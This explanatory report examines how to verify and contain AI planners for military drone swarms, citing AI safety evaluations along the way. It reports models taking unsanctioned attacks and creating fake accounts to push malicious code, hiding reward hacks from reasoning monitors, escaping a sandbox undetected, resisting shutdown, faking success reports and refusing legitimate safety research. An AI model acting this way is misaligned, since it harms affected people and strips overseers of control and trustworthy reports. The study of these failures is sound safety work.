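A model's false belief that the world was simulated explains less of a separate incident at AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately switched on internet access and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

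In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models showed similar results. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

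A commander can't tell whether a planner will follow a rule by asking if it understands the rule. The planner might correctly state that flying over a boundary would endanger an airliner and then send a drone over it anyway. Testers have to observe what the planner does when a jammer's signal comes from the other side of the boundary.

### Recklessness and a separate goal

Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond their assigned task or tried to evade oversight. It calls their behavior reckless, meaning that they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The robot dog that resisted shutdown in Palisade Research's test may likewise have been trying to finish its patrol.

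In the search mission, a reckless planner and one with a goal of its own could both ignore a recall. The reckless planner keeps the drones out because it hasn't found the jammer. The other may be trying to maintain unbroken radio contact while giving the search as its reason. Testers can distinguish them by sending one recall before the planner finds the jammer and another afterward. A planner that disobeys only the first recall is probably overvaluing its task, whereas one that holds the relay in place both times is pursuing a different goal.

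A reckless planner and one with a separate goal can be equally dangerous to the people under the drones, but they call for different fixes. Clear limits, repeated orders and a permitted way to give up address recklessness, because the planner is still trying to do what the commander asked. These measures are less effective against a planner with a separate goal, which might obey each limit while looking for actions the limits don't cover.

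There is some evidence that language models can pursue goals separate from their users' goals. Anthropic describes case studies in which a model acted on a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model or steer a human coworker. An earlier Anthropic experiment, recounted in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, suggests how such aims might arise. A model trained on real coding tasks learned to cheat on them. It then also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. If this effect extends to drones, a vendor whose simulator rewards shortcuts could end up with a planner that also behaves in more harmful ways.

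Other tests are more reassuring. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety tests, fewer than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's outputs in monitored use circumvented a restriction. That rate is low, but if a planner made 300 decisions per mission, each with a 0.01% risk, about 3% of missions would include at least one circumvention. The true rate for drones could be far lower or higher, because the 0.01% figure comes from a different kind of work.

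### Models that suspect a test

Good test results are weaker evidence if the model behaves well because it has recognized the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting any differently. Anthropic therefore used tools that read a model's internal activations to look for cases in which awareness of a test affected a specific choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The effect is harmless if the model only explained itself more carefully,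 but if the model would otherwise have broken a rule, the audit provides little evidence of how it behaves in use.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in reconstructions of the incidents. One attributes the improvement to better training, the other to the models' awareness of the evaluation. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

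A drone planner might obey recalls only when it suspects that engineers are testing it. It might also mistake a real mission for an exercise and act carelessly. Armed forces may make this mistake more likely because they rehearse with the same equipment and maps that they use in war.

Drone engineers have an advantage over testers of general assistants because they control the prompt, which is the planner's only source of information about the mission. They can build test prompts from recordings of real missions, with their irregular coordinates, late messages and sensor errors. This method works best for testing single decisions. Once the planner departs from the recorded mission, a simulator has to generate the results, and implausible results could reveal that the mission is a test.

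### When written reasoning leaves something out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An overseer can read it for signs of an unintended aim, and some drone software already logs the model's explanation of its plan. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended this monitoring alongside other safety methods but warned that it is imperfect and may be fragile.

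Letting the reward depend on a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less useful for detecting reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward depended on the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the run, features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start and 36.4% at the end. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, which suggests that the training pressure caused the decline.

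If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the model's text fell from about 89 to 80, while the number left out rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have reported a modest improvement even though the total rose.

Developers have accidentally let the reward function see a model's written reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning in training Claude Mythos Preview and also affected two other Claude models. OpenAI made a similar mistake. The effect on finished models is uncertain. A Redwood Research reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of evidence that its mistake had not damaged monitoring. A military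 contractor that trains a planner further could repeat the error by rewarding explanations that sound compliant. The planner might then learn to stop writing "crossing the boundary saves time" without learning to stay inside the boundary.

More capable models also need to write out their reasoning less. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, define an agent's monitorability as the extent to which overseers can catch it doing something undesirable, and report that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening. According to the AISI team's figures, reported by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up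 to about six minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

A person needs perhaps a minute to choose a replacement for a relay drone, so a model of this strength could make the choice without writing down its reason. The finding applies less to the small models that a drone group might carry for use when jamming cuts off its data center. Those models may depend more on written steps, but they also make more ordinary mistakes.

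A model's written reasoning can mislead an overseer even when it is extensive. Anthropic ran its new reasoning monitors on the old incidents, and they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's text led them to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers interrupted the model to ask about real-world harm, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers. The figure rose to 27% when they described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

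Watching actions avoids this problem but has its own limits. In an AISI test, researchers asked models to escape a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. Drone actions are easier to judge than computer commands, because a position outside the square is a violation however the planner explains it. But an order to move the relay is harder to judge, since the same command can serve the search or the planner's own goal.

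### Refusing an order

Unlike scripted and learned planners, a language-model planner could refuse an order on grounds nobody wrote into it as a rule or reward. In the AISI escape test, Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of its runs. A military customer might consider a planner defective if it refused orders that often, but soldiers in many armed forces have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders.

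Suppose the jammer is on the roof of a working hospital, and the commander orders the group to strike the building. A planner that refuses is misaligned with the commander, but if the strike would be unlawful, anyone who wants armed forces to obey the law should welcome the refusal. Training a planner to pass a test that counts every refusal as a failure would remove this behavior.

The case for refusal depends on the planner being right, but the planner may lack the facts. Whether an attack on a hospital is lawful depends on how the enemy is using it, what warning the attacker has given and how many people are inside. The prompt may contain none of these facts, while the commander may know all of them, or know that the building has been empty for a week. An enemy who learned which markings trigger refusals could also paint them on a roof to prevent an attack.

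Models also refuse harmless requests. In an AISI study summarized by Daily AI News, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with legitimate safety research, citing concerns about its direction and scope. AISI later found that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused such work substantially less often. Replacing one model version with the next can therefore change which orders an armed force's planner accepts, even if its instructions stay the same.

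How the planner refuses may matter as much as whether it refuses. If it says it will not carry out the strike, keeps the relay in place and waits, people can then supply a missing fact, overrule the planner or reconsider the order. If it quietly sends the drones to search elsewhere and reports that it couldn't find the hospital, it deceives the commander, even if the strike was unlawful. This deception would also be hard to tell from the ordinary false reports of success that Ramos Silva and Burke recorded. An open refusal may still do damage mid-mission, for instance if the planner declines to move a drone that is about to lose its link. Engineers would therefore have to specify what the drone group does while it waits for an answer.

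### A translator that works once

Most of this evidence concerns models that worked for hours, received the results of their actions and had powerful tools. A model that only translates an order into a behavior tree before launch, as in CommandSwarm, has little scope to pursue an aim. It is no longer running when a recall order arrives, so it can't ignore the order. It also receives no radio reports, can't react to an inspection during the mission, and keeps no memory that would let it plan across missions.

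Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests models for situational awareness and the ability to reason about ways around oversight. It treats both as prerequisites for scheming, which is the knowing and deceptive pursuit of a misaligned objective. A model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully in use. A strong model might pass them, but a designer can get part of the same protection by giving the model few facts and only one chance to act.

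The tree is then the model's only means of influence, and people can inspect it. If the model may only arrange the six lines of the search mission's tree, it can produce 720 (6!) different trees, and a model checker could examine them all before the first mission. A hidden rule to ignore recalls after a certain date would need a condition that reads the date, and the list of permitted parts can omit that condition.

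A language model used only as a translator can still have biases. If it tends to prioritize the search over the relay, as in the earlier example, a hundred missions could share the same fault. This fault can arise without any strategy or knowledge of overseers, and a specification that covers the relay would expose it. Limiting the model to translation offers less protection as designers add features that make the planner more useful. A memory of past missions lets one flight influence the next, feedback lets the model respond to being watched, and a longer list of commands gives it more ways to reach an unintended goal.

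## Fixed checks around a planner that cannot be verified

Developers who want to use a learned policy or a language model as a planner often propose a compromise called run-time assurance. The planner suggests each action, and a small piece of verified code decides whether the drones carry it out.

Fighter jets already use a fixed check to protect human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying. A check on a planner could likewise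 work without anyone understanding how the planner makes its choices.

### The Simplex architecture and ASTM F3269

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from 1998. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simpler safe controller that handles dangerous situations, and a monitor that decides which of the two controls the system. Engineers first used the design to test complex new controllers and to update control software on running systems. In a drone group, the planner would be the high-performance controller, and the safe controller might be a script that flies the drones home.

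The monitor can't wait until a drone breaks a rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no braking can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the vehicle in a safe set, which contains only states from which the fallback still works. For a drone flying toward a boundary, the condition is

d ≥ v² / 2a

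where d is the distance to the boundary, v the speed and a the braking rate. A drone that flies at 15 meters per second and brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 22.5 m to stop. If the monitor runs once a second, the drone may fly another 15 m first, so the monitor has to intervene 37.5 m from the boundary. The 50 m limit in the search mission's tree leaves 12.5 m to spare.

The safe set often has no simple formula. In that case, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the drone's current state and intervene while the simulated recovery still ends safely, for instance with a quadcopter hovering or a fixed-wing aircraft circling.

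ASTM turned this approach into an aviation standard, F3269. According to NASA, the standard grew out of the agency's work on a "deterministic safety net" around an untrusted system, and ASTM published the first version in October 2017. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to showing before flight that a complex function is safe. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehavior, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function when necessary.

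In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain two demands behind the standard. The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the planner's job would otherwise require. The planner may also operate only in conditions where a monitor can detect its misbehavior and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing for some condition, designers must add it or forbid the planner to operate there. In one of their examples, a German cargo drone ends its flight if it violates a geofence, so that it can't fly over a populated area.

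The main advantage of a fixed check is that it doesn't get harder to verify as the planner gets more complex. A vendor could replace a small neural network with a large language model and keep the same proof for the check. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should add to some existing confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) applies the idea to groups. Its design places a monitor on isolated hardware between the software that manages the swarm and the software that keeps each drone flying. Theoretical calculations suggest that the design could meet a target of one hazardous failure per 10 million flight hours, but only if the monitor scores above 0.9991 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

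### BAE's governance layer and PEACE's validator

Developers differ widely in how much they expect the check to cover. *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), from the British arms company BAE Systems, describes a hypothetical drone team that finds a target, chooses a drone for the strike and then stops, because a human must make the next decision. Separate parts of the software handle quick reactions, tactical choices and longer-term planning. A deterministic governance layer checks every action they propose against rules of engagement, human authorization, safety policies, geofences and operational boundaries. BAE gives no test data on how well the system works, so its description is evidence only of what the company wants to build.

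PEACE, the single-drone system in which a language model writes a plan for fixed code to carry out, has a much narrower safety validator. It checks every movement command against an altitude range and a horizontal geofence around the takeoff point. If the requested altitude is out of range, the validator changes it to the nearest permitted value. If a command would cross the geofence, the validator aborts it and reports the failure so that the model can try a new plan. Uysal and colleagues note that engineers can verify this check separately from the language model because it involves only geometry. But after an abort, control returns to the model, not to a separate safe controller as it would in a Simplex design.

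BAE's list comes closer to what a commander cares about, but some of its rules depend on judgments that fixed code can't make. Suppose the rules of engagement forbid a strike if any civilian is within 100 m of the target. Code can compare a distance with 100 m without error, but the distance comes from camera software that may mistake a civilian for a soldier. Authorization is easier to check because code can look for a valid approval, but someone still has to specify whether approval to attack a tank formation applies after the tanks have scattered.

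### The argument for containment

The case for relying on such checks has four premises:

1. Every harmful act breaks a written rule.
2. Every act passes through the check.
3. The check has a correct picture of the world.
4. The fallback is safe.

If all four premises are true and the checking code works correctly, an unverified planner can't cause harm. Engineers can often prove that the code is correct, but the premises are harder to establish because they also concern the rules, the sensors and the battlefield.

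### A search that breaks no rule

Suppose the planner divides the southern 18 cells of the search mission among five drones and keeps the sixth as a relay. Ignoring travel time, the five drones finish these cells within eight minutes. They then search the same cells again until their batteries reach 20%, and fly home. Every drone stays inside the boundary, the relay stays in place, and no recall arrives, so the plan breaks no rule about movement. But half the area goes unsearched, and the plan could put people in danger if the commander takes the drones' return as a sign that the area is clear.

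Similar failures appear in experiments. In *AeroEval*, Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026) asked language models to write programs for five types of drone mission, such as farm surveys and tower inspections. Of 293 candidate programs, 151 passed checks of their syntax, commands and apparent match with the request. But 103 of those failed in simulation, some because they left part of the area uncovered. The main experiments used o3-mini, an older model, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. They do show that a program can look right and use only permitted commands but still fail to achieve the mission's purpose.

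A language model isn't a dependable replacement for the missing rule. When Astu and colleagues used one to judge completed flights, it accepted 3 of the 12 flights that experts had rejected.

Engineers can instead write a rule for the whole group. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) explains that every drone can pass its own check while the group fails at a shared duty, such as covering an area. It also says that a monitor should treat missing reports as "unknown" rather than as a sign that all is well.

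The rule also needs a deadline, because a drone could always search the remaining cells later. At full speed, five drones search 25 cells in ten minutes. A rule that requires 20 different cells by then allows for some delay and still catches the plan that stops at 18. But detecting the problem doesn't solve it:

| Requirement | What the check needs to know | What the check can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the boundary | Position and speed | Stop or turn the drone |
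| Turn back at 20% battery | Battery charge | Send the drone home |
| Obey a recall | Whether the order has arrived | Send the drone home |
| Keep a relay in place | All drones' positions and radio links | Hold the relay, but not find a good replacement |
| Search every cell | Which ground the sensors have covered | Raise an alarm |

Blocking a bad move doesn't get any cells searched. To complete the search, the fallback would have to be a second planner, such as a script that sweeps the square row by row.

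Some rules can't be checked at run time. Zheng and colleagues point out that a rule may depend on future events, on facts the sensors can't observe, or on calculations that take too long during flight.

### Inaction, reports and wrong positions

A planner can also do harm by failing to act. If it ignores a recall and leaves the relay drone in place, a check that only inspects proposed actions has no action to block. Under F3269, the monitor can watch the aircraft's behavior as well as the planner's output. It could, for example, take over if a drone hasn't turned for home within five seconds of receiving a recall.

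PEACE's validator checks movements, but messages can also cause harm. A false report that all 36 cells are clear could do more damage than a wrong turn. Designers can reduce this risk by having fixed code compile the report from position and sensor records rather than from the planner's output.

Those records may be wrong, especially near a jammer. Zongo and Wei (2026) studied this problem in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, using simulated city traffic with about 65 small drones per run. A learned policy changed the drones' speeds to keep them at least 100 m apart. The researchers then corrupted the satellite navigation data with position errors of up to 60 m in each direction, chosen to hide approaching collisions as much as possible.

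The study compared two safeguards, both of which calculated the most dangerous situation consistent with the corrupted data. The first replaced any action that failed a safety formula in that situation, and it barely helped. The second gave the policy the worst-case data and let it choose the action, which reduced near-collisions by 90%.

This is evidence that a check on actions can fail even when its designers have planned for bad data. It is weaker evidence for leaving the decision to the planner, because the policy in this experiment had already learned to avoid collisions and so responded well to a warning. A planner with a misaligned goal might use better information to pursue that goal more effectively.

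In the search mission, a 60 m position error could put a drone outside the boundary while its reported position still met the 50 m limit. Adding the error to the 37.5 m needed for stopping gives a limit of 97.5 m, which would keep the drones out of about 13% of the square. The check would be safer, but the drones would have to search the outer strip from a distance or leave it unsearched.

### Fallbacks that do damage

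Flying home is a sensible fallback for a searching drone, but if the relay drone flies home, the others lose contact with the commander. If all six drones fly home at once, they converge over one launch point, so the fallback also has to keep them apart.

Slightly changing an action can also be dangerous. Suppose a planner orders a drone to climb to 130 m to clear a 125 m mast, but the altitude limit is 120 m. A check that lowers the target to 120 m sends the drone into the mast unless another system detects the obstacle. PEACE's validator makes this kind of correction, and its two rules don't cover obstacles.

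The check must also intervene while a safe option remains. If the launch point is midway along the southern edge, the northern corners are about 3.35 km away, a flight of nearly four minutes at 15 meters per second. If a drone with 20% battery can't make that flight against the wind, it has no safe way home from there. Under the coverage rule in F3269, designers would have to raise the battery limit or keep drones out of those corners.

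Two checks may require different fallbacks, just as the battery and boundary rules conflicted in the hand-written tree. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the standard requires a clear order of priority, which the designer chooses. Designers can also keep the drone on the fallback until a specified condition is met, which prevents it from switching rapidly between controllers. So the fallback needs the same verification as any other scripted planner.

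### Checking a tree before launch

A second method finishes the language model's work before the drones take off:

1. The model turns the order into a behavior tree, using only permitted conditions and actions.
2. Fixed code translates the tree into a form that a model checker can read.
3. The model checker compares the tree with a specification and returns any counterexample to the language model, which tries again.
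4. The drones fly the approved tree without the language model.

CommandSwarm covers the first step and checks the tree's format, but Majeed and Majid leave formal verification to future work. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) implements the whole sequence for farm robots. One Claude instance writes the mission, and a separate instance writes the specification from the same request. A GPT-5 model reviews sample missions that would satisfy the specification. If it approves them, the model checker SPIN checks the mission against the specification.

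They tried 14 requests five times each, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. Requests with exact instructions succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, vaguer ones in 19 of 25, and those from working farmers in all 20. The review also caught an ambiguity in a request for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading at each tree, two at each, or two between them. The reviewing model rejected the first interpretation it received, and the system corrected itself.

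However, the check missed a more basic error. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The planning model had the field's dimensions, but the specification covered task order, not the field's boundary. The robot would have driven out of the field on a mission that had passed its formal check. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need rules that apply to every mission. In a drone group, people should write and review the standing rules on boundaries, batteries and recalls themselves, so that a language model can't leave them out.

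This method handles the half-finished search better than a check on individual moves. The model only needs to track whether the drones have finished the southern and northern halves. The specification requires them to finish both unless they find the jammer, receive a recall or run low on battery. A tree that never sends a drone north fails verification before launch, and Serbinowska and colleagues' tool can display the counterexample tick by tick. But the proof depends on the model's assumptions, such as those about wind, whereas a run-time check can respond to the drone's measured position.

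In *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues (2024) build run-time monitors into the behavior tree itself. A model checker can then verify the tree, the monitor and the response to a warning together, which matters because a correct warning is useless if the tree does not respond to it.

### What a fixed tree can't do

A drone group that flies only an approved tree loses much of the advantage of a language-model planner. If the enemy starts moving the jammer, or a convoy of refugees enters the square, the group can respond only if the tree already has a suitable branch. The commander also can't redirect the drones by radioing a plain-language order such as "search around the quarry first".

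The model could write a new tree during the mission, but someone would have to check it and send it to every drone. Writing a tree takes seconds, and checking a simple one may take less than a minute. Simulated flights take longer, and successful runs in AeroEval took from about two minutes to 2.4 hours, including repeated attempts. Jamming could also prevent the new tree from reaching the drones. It is more practical for the drones to carry several approved trees and let the operator switch between them, as long as engineers have also checked what happens during a switch.

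Checks in flight let the planner act more freely, since it can respond to the convoy in any way the rules permit, but nobody has examined the whole plan in advance. For an order as predictable as the search mission, the approved tree is the better choice, with run-time checks for the boundary and battery. A planner that keeps deciding in flight makes more sense when the mission changes faster than people can approve new trees.

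### Which failures these checks address

Fixed checks work best against faults in the code. If the planner's battery limit is mistyped, a separate check with the correct number still sends the drone home. The check does not help if engineers copied the same error into it.

A check can catch a badly chosen objective only if it measures success differently from the reward. If a planner has drones circle corners to collect points, a monitor that counts a cell as searched when a drone enters it would pass this behavior, while one that records which ground the sensors have covered would flag it.

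Movement checks can miss goal misgeneralization. The learned policy that patrols roads, for example, breaks no movement rule. A coverage rule would reveal the unsearched cells but wouldn't correct the policy's goal.

A planner that strategically pursues a misaligned goal could pass ordinary tests by behaving well whenever it suspects one. Fixed code applies the same boundary rule whether or not the planner suspects a test, but it protects only against acts the rules cover, and only when the sensors report the situation correctly. Within those limits, a commander can contain a planner without knowing its goal, but still depends on what the planner is trying to achieve for everything the rules permit.

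## Whether competition pushes militaries toward planners they cannot verify

Even where an approved behavior tree would serve it better, an armed force might buy a planner that decides in flight because it expects its rivals to have one. The argument that competition pushes armed forces this way has four premises:

1. Planners that adapt during a mission win more contested missions than planners that follow a script.
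2. Buyers see this advantage sooner than they see the risk.
3. Verification takes time, and a rival may not spend it.
4. Armed forces and governments therefore relax their demands for verification.

The argument also depends on adaptable planners being hard to verify, which is only partly true. A behavior tree adapts to any event its designers foresaw, and a model checker can examine the tree. Competition threatens verification mainly where armed forces need a planner that can handle events nobody foresaw.

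### A game between two rivals

Suppose countries A and B each choose between fielding an unverified planner now and verifying it first. If both verify, each scores 0. If only one fields, it gains 2 points from its head start and its rival loses 6, since falling behind could cost a country a war. If both field, neither has an advantage. Fielding also carries an expected cost of failures, c, which is the chance of a serious failure, such as drones attacking their own side, multiplied by the damage. With these invented numbers, country A scores as follows:

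| Cost of failures (c) | B verifies: A verifies / A fields | B fields: A verifies / A fields | A's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 1 | −6 / −1 | Field, whatever B does |
| 3 | 0 / −1 | −6 / −3 | Do the same as B |
| 7 | 0 / −5 | −6 / −7 | Verify, whatever B does |

If the other country verifies, fielding is the best reply only when c is below 2. If the other country fields, the threshold rises to 6. When c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries field and score −1, although each would have scored 0 if both had verified.

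When c is 3, A's better choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to field. If A puts that probability at q, verifying scores −6q on average and fielding scores −1 − 2q, so fielding is better whenever q is above 25%. A country could therefore rush because of a mistaken belief about its rival, and the rival could rush in response.

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, notes that some senior US defense leaders think the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump asserts that competitors already use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

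A capable enemy makes it more dangerous both to fall behind and to field a planner with undiscovered flaws. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defense secretary that the United States could lose bases or overflight rights in allied countries after a friendly-fire incident or civilian deaths. Adversaries might therefore try to trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

### Direct comparisons between kinds of planner

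A fair test of the first premise would compare scripted, learned and language-model planners with the same drones, enemy and jamming. Existing comparisons are much narrower, and several favor fixed code. Park and colleagues' learned drones finished sooner when their mothership followed fixed rules, and a script did better than the language models in Ramos Silva and Burke's single-drone trials. Fixed code was also far better than language models at choosing which notes drones should forward to one another.

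Learned policies have done best in air combat, but the Swiss commander policy was tested against opponents that chose their tactics at random, and Heron Systems' program flew a single aircraft against one opponent. Neither result shows that a learned planner would divide a group's tasks better than a good script.

The comparisons that favor code mostly involve decisions that someone could specify in advance, where a script should do well. Adaptive planners are supposed to do better when something unexpected happens. Suppose a script completes 95% of missions that go as expected and 30% of those that bring a surprise, while an adaptive planner completes 85% and 70%. The adaptive planner does better overall only if more than one mission in five brings a surprise. Nobody has published how often that happens in real drone operations, and the rate probably varies a great deal between guarding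 a base and attacking a moving army.

Jamming cuts drones off from their operators, which makes a planner that can respond without help more valuable. But it can also cut a language-model planner off from its data center. If the planner then has to use a smaller model that completes 75% of ordinary missions and 50% of surprising ones, it outperforms the script only when more than half of missions involve a surprise.

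Cheap drones make the problem worse because they carry little computing power. A model with 10 billion parameters, about the size of those on the vehicles in Scout AI's demonstration, needs 5 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter. A learned controller with 1.3 million parameters needs about 5 megabytes at full precision, and a behavior tree can need far less. Jamming therefore favors scripts and small learned policies over language models, at least until small language models improve or suitable chips become cheap enough to lose.

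An intelligent enemy also exploits patterns in a planner's behavior. An enemy who noticed that a policy patrols roads could hide every jammer in the woods, where the policy would find none. A script's behavior has patterns too, but its owners can read the script and look for weaknesses before the enemy does.

### Ukraine and China

The war in Ukraine has mostly rewarded adaptation by people. Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in one year, but according to Defense One, those units generally use one operator per drone. Swarm software such as Swarmer's is still an exception there.

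Consistent with this evidence, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the war in Ukraine showed the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He was describing a way of organizing a military in which soldiers, engineers and companies learn together and revise their equipment quickly. Scripts can be part of that kind of adaptation, as the same-day change to a landing tactic during OFFSET showed.

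Chinese state media reports of a 200-drone test and a 96-drone swarm are more directly about drone groups, but neither shows what kind of planner the drones used. The planners could have been scripted, since fixed auction rules can allocate tasks among 200 drones and a behavior tree can finish a mission without a signal.

Chinese developers have language models that can attempt to plan for drone groups. In Iannoli and colleagues' simulated coverage and irrigation missions, the Chinese model GLM 4.7 did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The experiment had no enemy and no jamming, and the researchers were not working for the Chinese military. The result makes a Chinese language-model planner plausible, which may be enough to worry an American buyer in the game above, but it doesn't show that Chinese forces have fielded one.

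### What buyers learn from exercises

Simple arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose a new planner completes 70% of exercises and the old one 40%, but the new planner also has a 3% chance in each exercise of a serious failure, such as ignoring a recall. After 20 exercises with each, the buyer can expect about 14 successes from the new planner and 8 from the old one, a difference that is easy to see. But there is a 54% chance that the buyer will have seen no serious failure of this kind from the new planner.

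In its largest purchase of planning software so far, the Pentagon is rewarding what vendors can show in a demonstration. On January 13, 2026, it opened a contest with up to $100 million in awards for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for groups of uncrewed vehicles. Vendors had to enter before the first of several sprints, and any vendor that failed to complete one would drop out, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Successful vendors could go straight to further contracts.

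The contest's organizers did consider this risk. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, one of the contest's sponsors, wanted the human to understand at all times what the system was doing and why. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes guidance that requires the software to give operators a realistic picture of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". For example, a commander might wrongly believe that a recall order had reached drones whose communications were jammed.

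These requirements are evidence that commanders value predictability, but they mainly cover what the operator can see. A display could show every drone's position and radio link correctly while the planner pursued the wrong goal, such as patrolling the roads. Only a test designed to expose that goal would reveal the risk.

The Pentagon has not yet made public how the contest weighed reliability against performance. On November 19, 2026, it said it would release results once the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The original plan allowed about six months for the contest.

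Private investors also expect demand for such software. Scout AI has raised $100 million, while its Pentagon contract for Ox, software that coordinates autonomous vehicles, is worth $11 million. The $100 million reflects expected sales to armed forces rather than the software's performance in contested missions.

### How long verification takes

The third premise applies unevenly to the three kinds of planner. A model checker can check a property of a realistic drone tree in under two minutes. People need much longer to write the specification and model the surroundings, but they can reuse much of that work when they change a branch, so a rival that skips these checks gains little time.

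Learned and language-model planners take longer to verify because verification relies mostly on testing. At ten flights a day, the 3,000 flawless flights needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 300 days, but orchestrator vendors had to be ready to begin the first sprint within ten days of selection. If a vendor then replaces the language model, the old flights are much weaker evidence about the new planner. Simulation is faster but omits surprises nobody programmed into it.

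A buyer who insists on evidence therefore has a competitive reason to prefer scripts, because it can get useful evidence about them sooner. Choosing a planner that is hard to verify saves most of the 300 days only if the buyer is willing to do without the evidence. The effect of competition depends on whether an armed force insists on that evidence.

"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in a November 2025 speech quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Troops who wait a year for a tested planner may die for lack of one. That is a serious argument, particularly in wartime, but a planner that turns on its own side, or reports unsearched ground as clear, increases the operational risk to troops.

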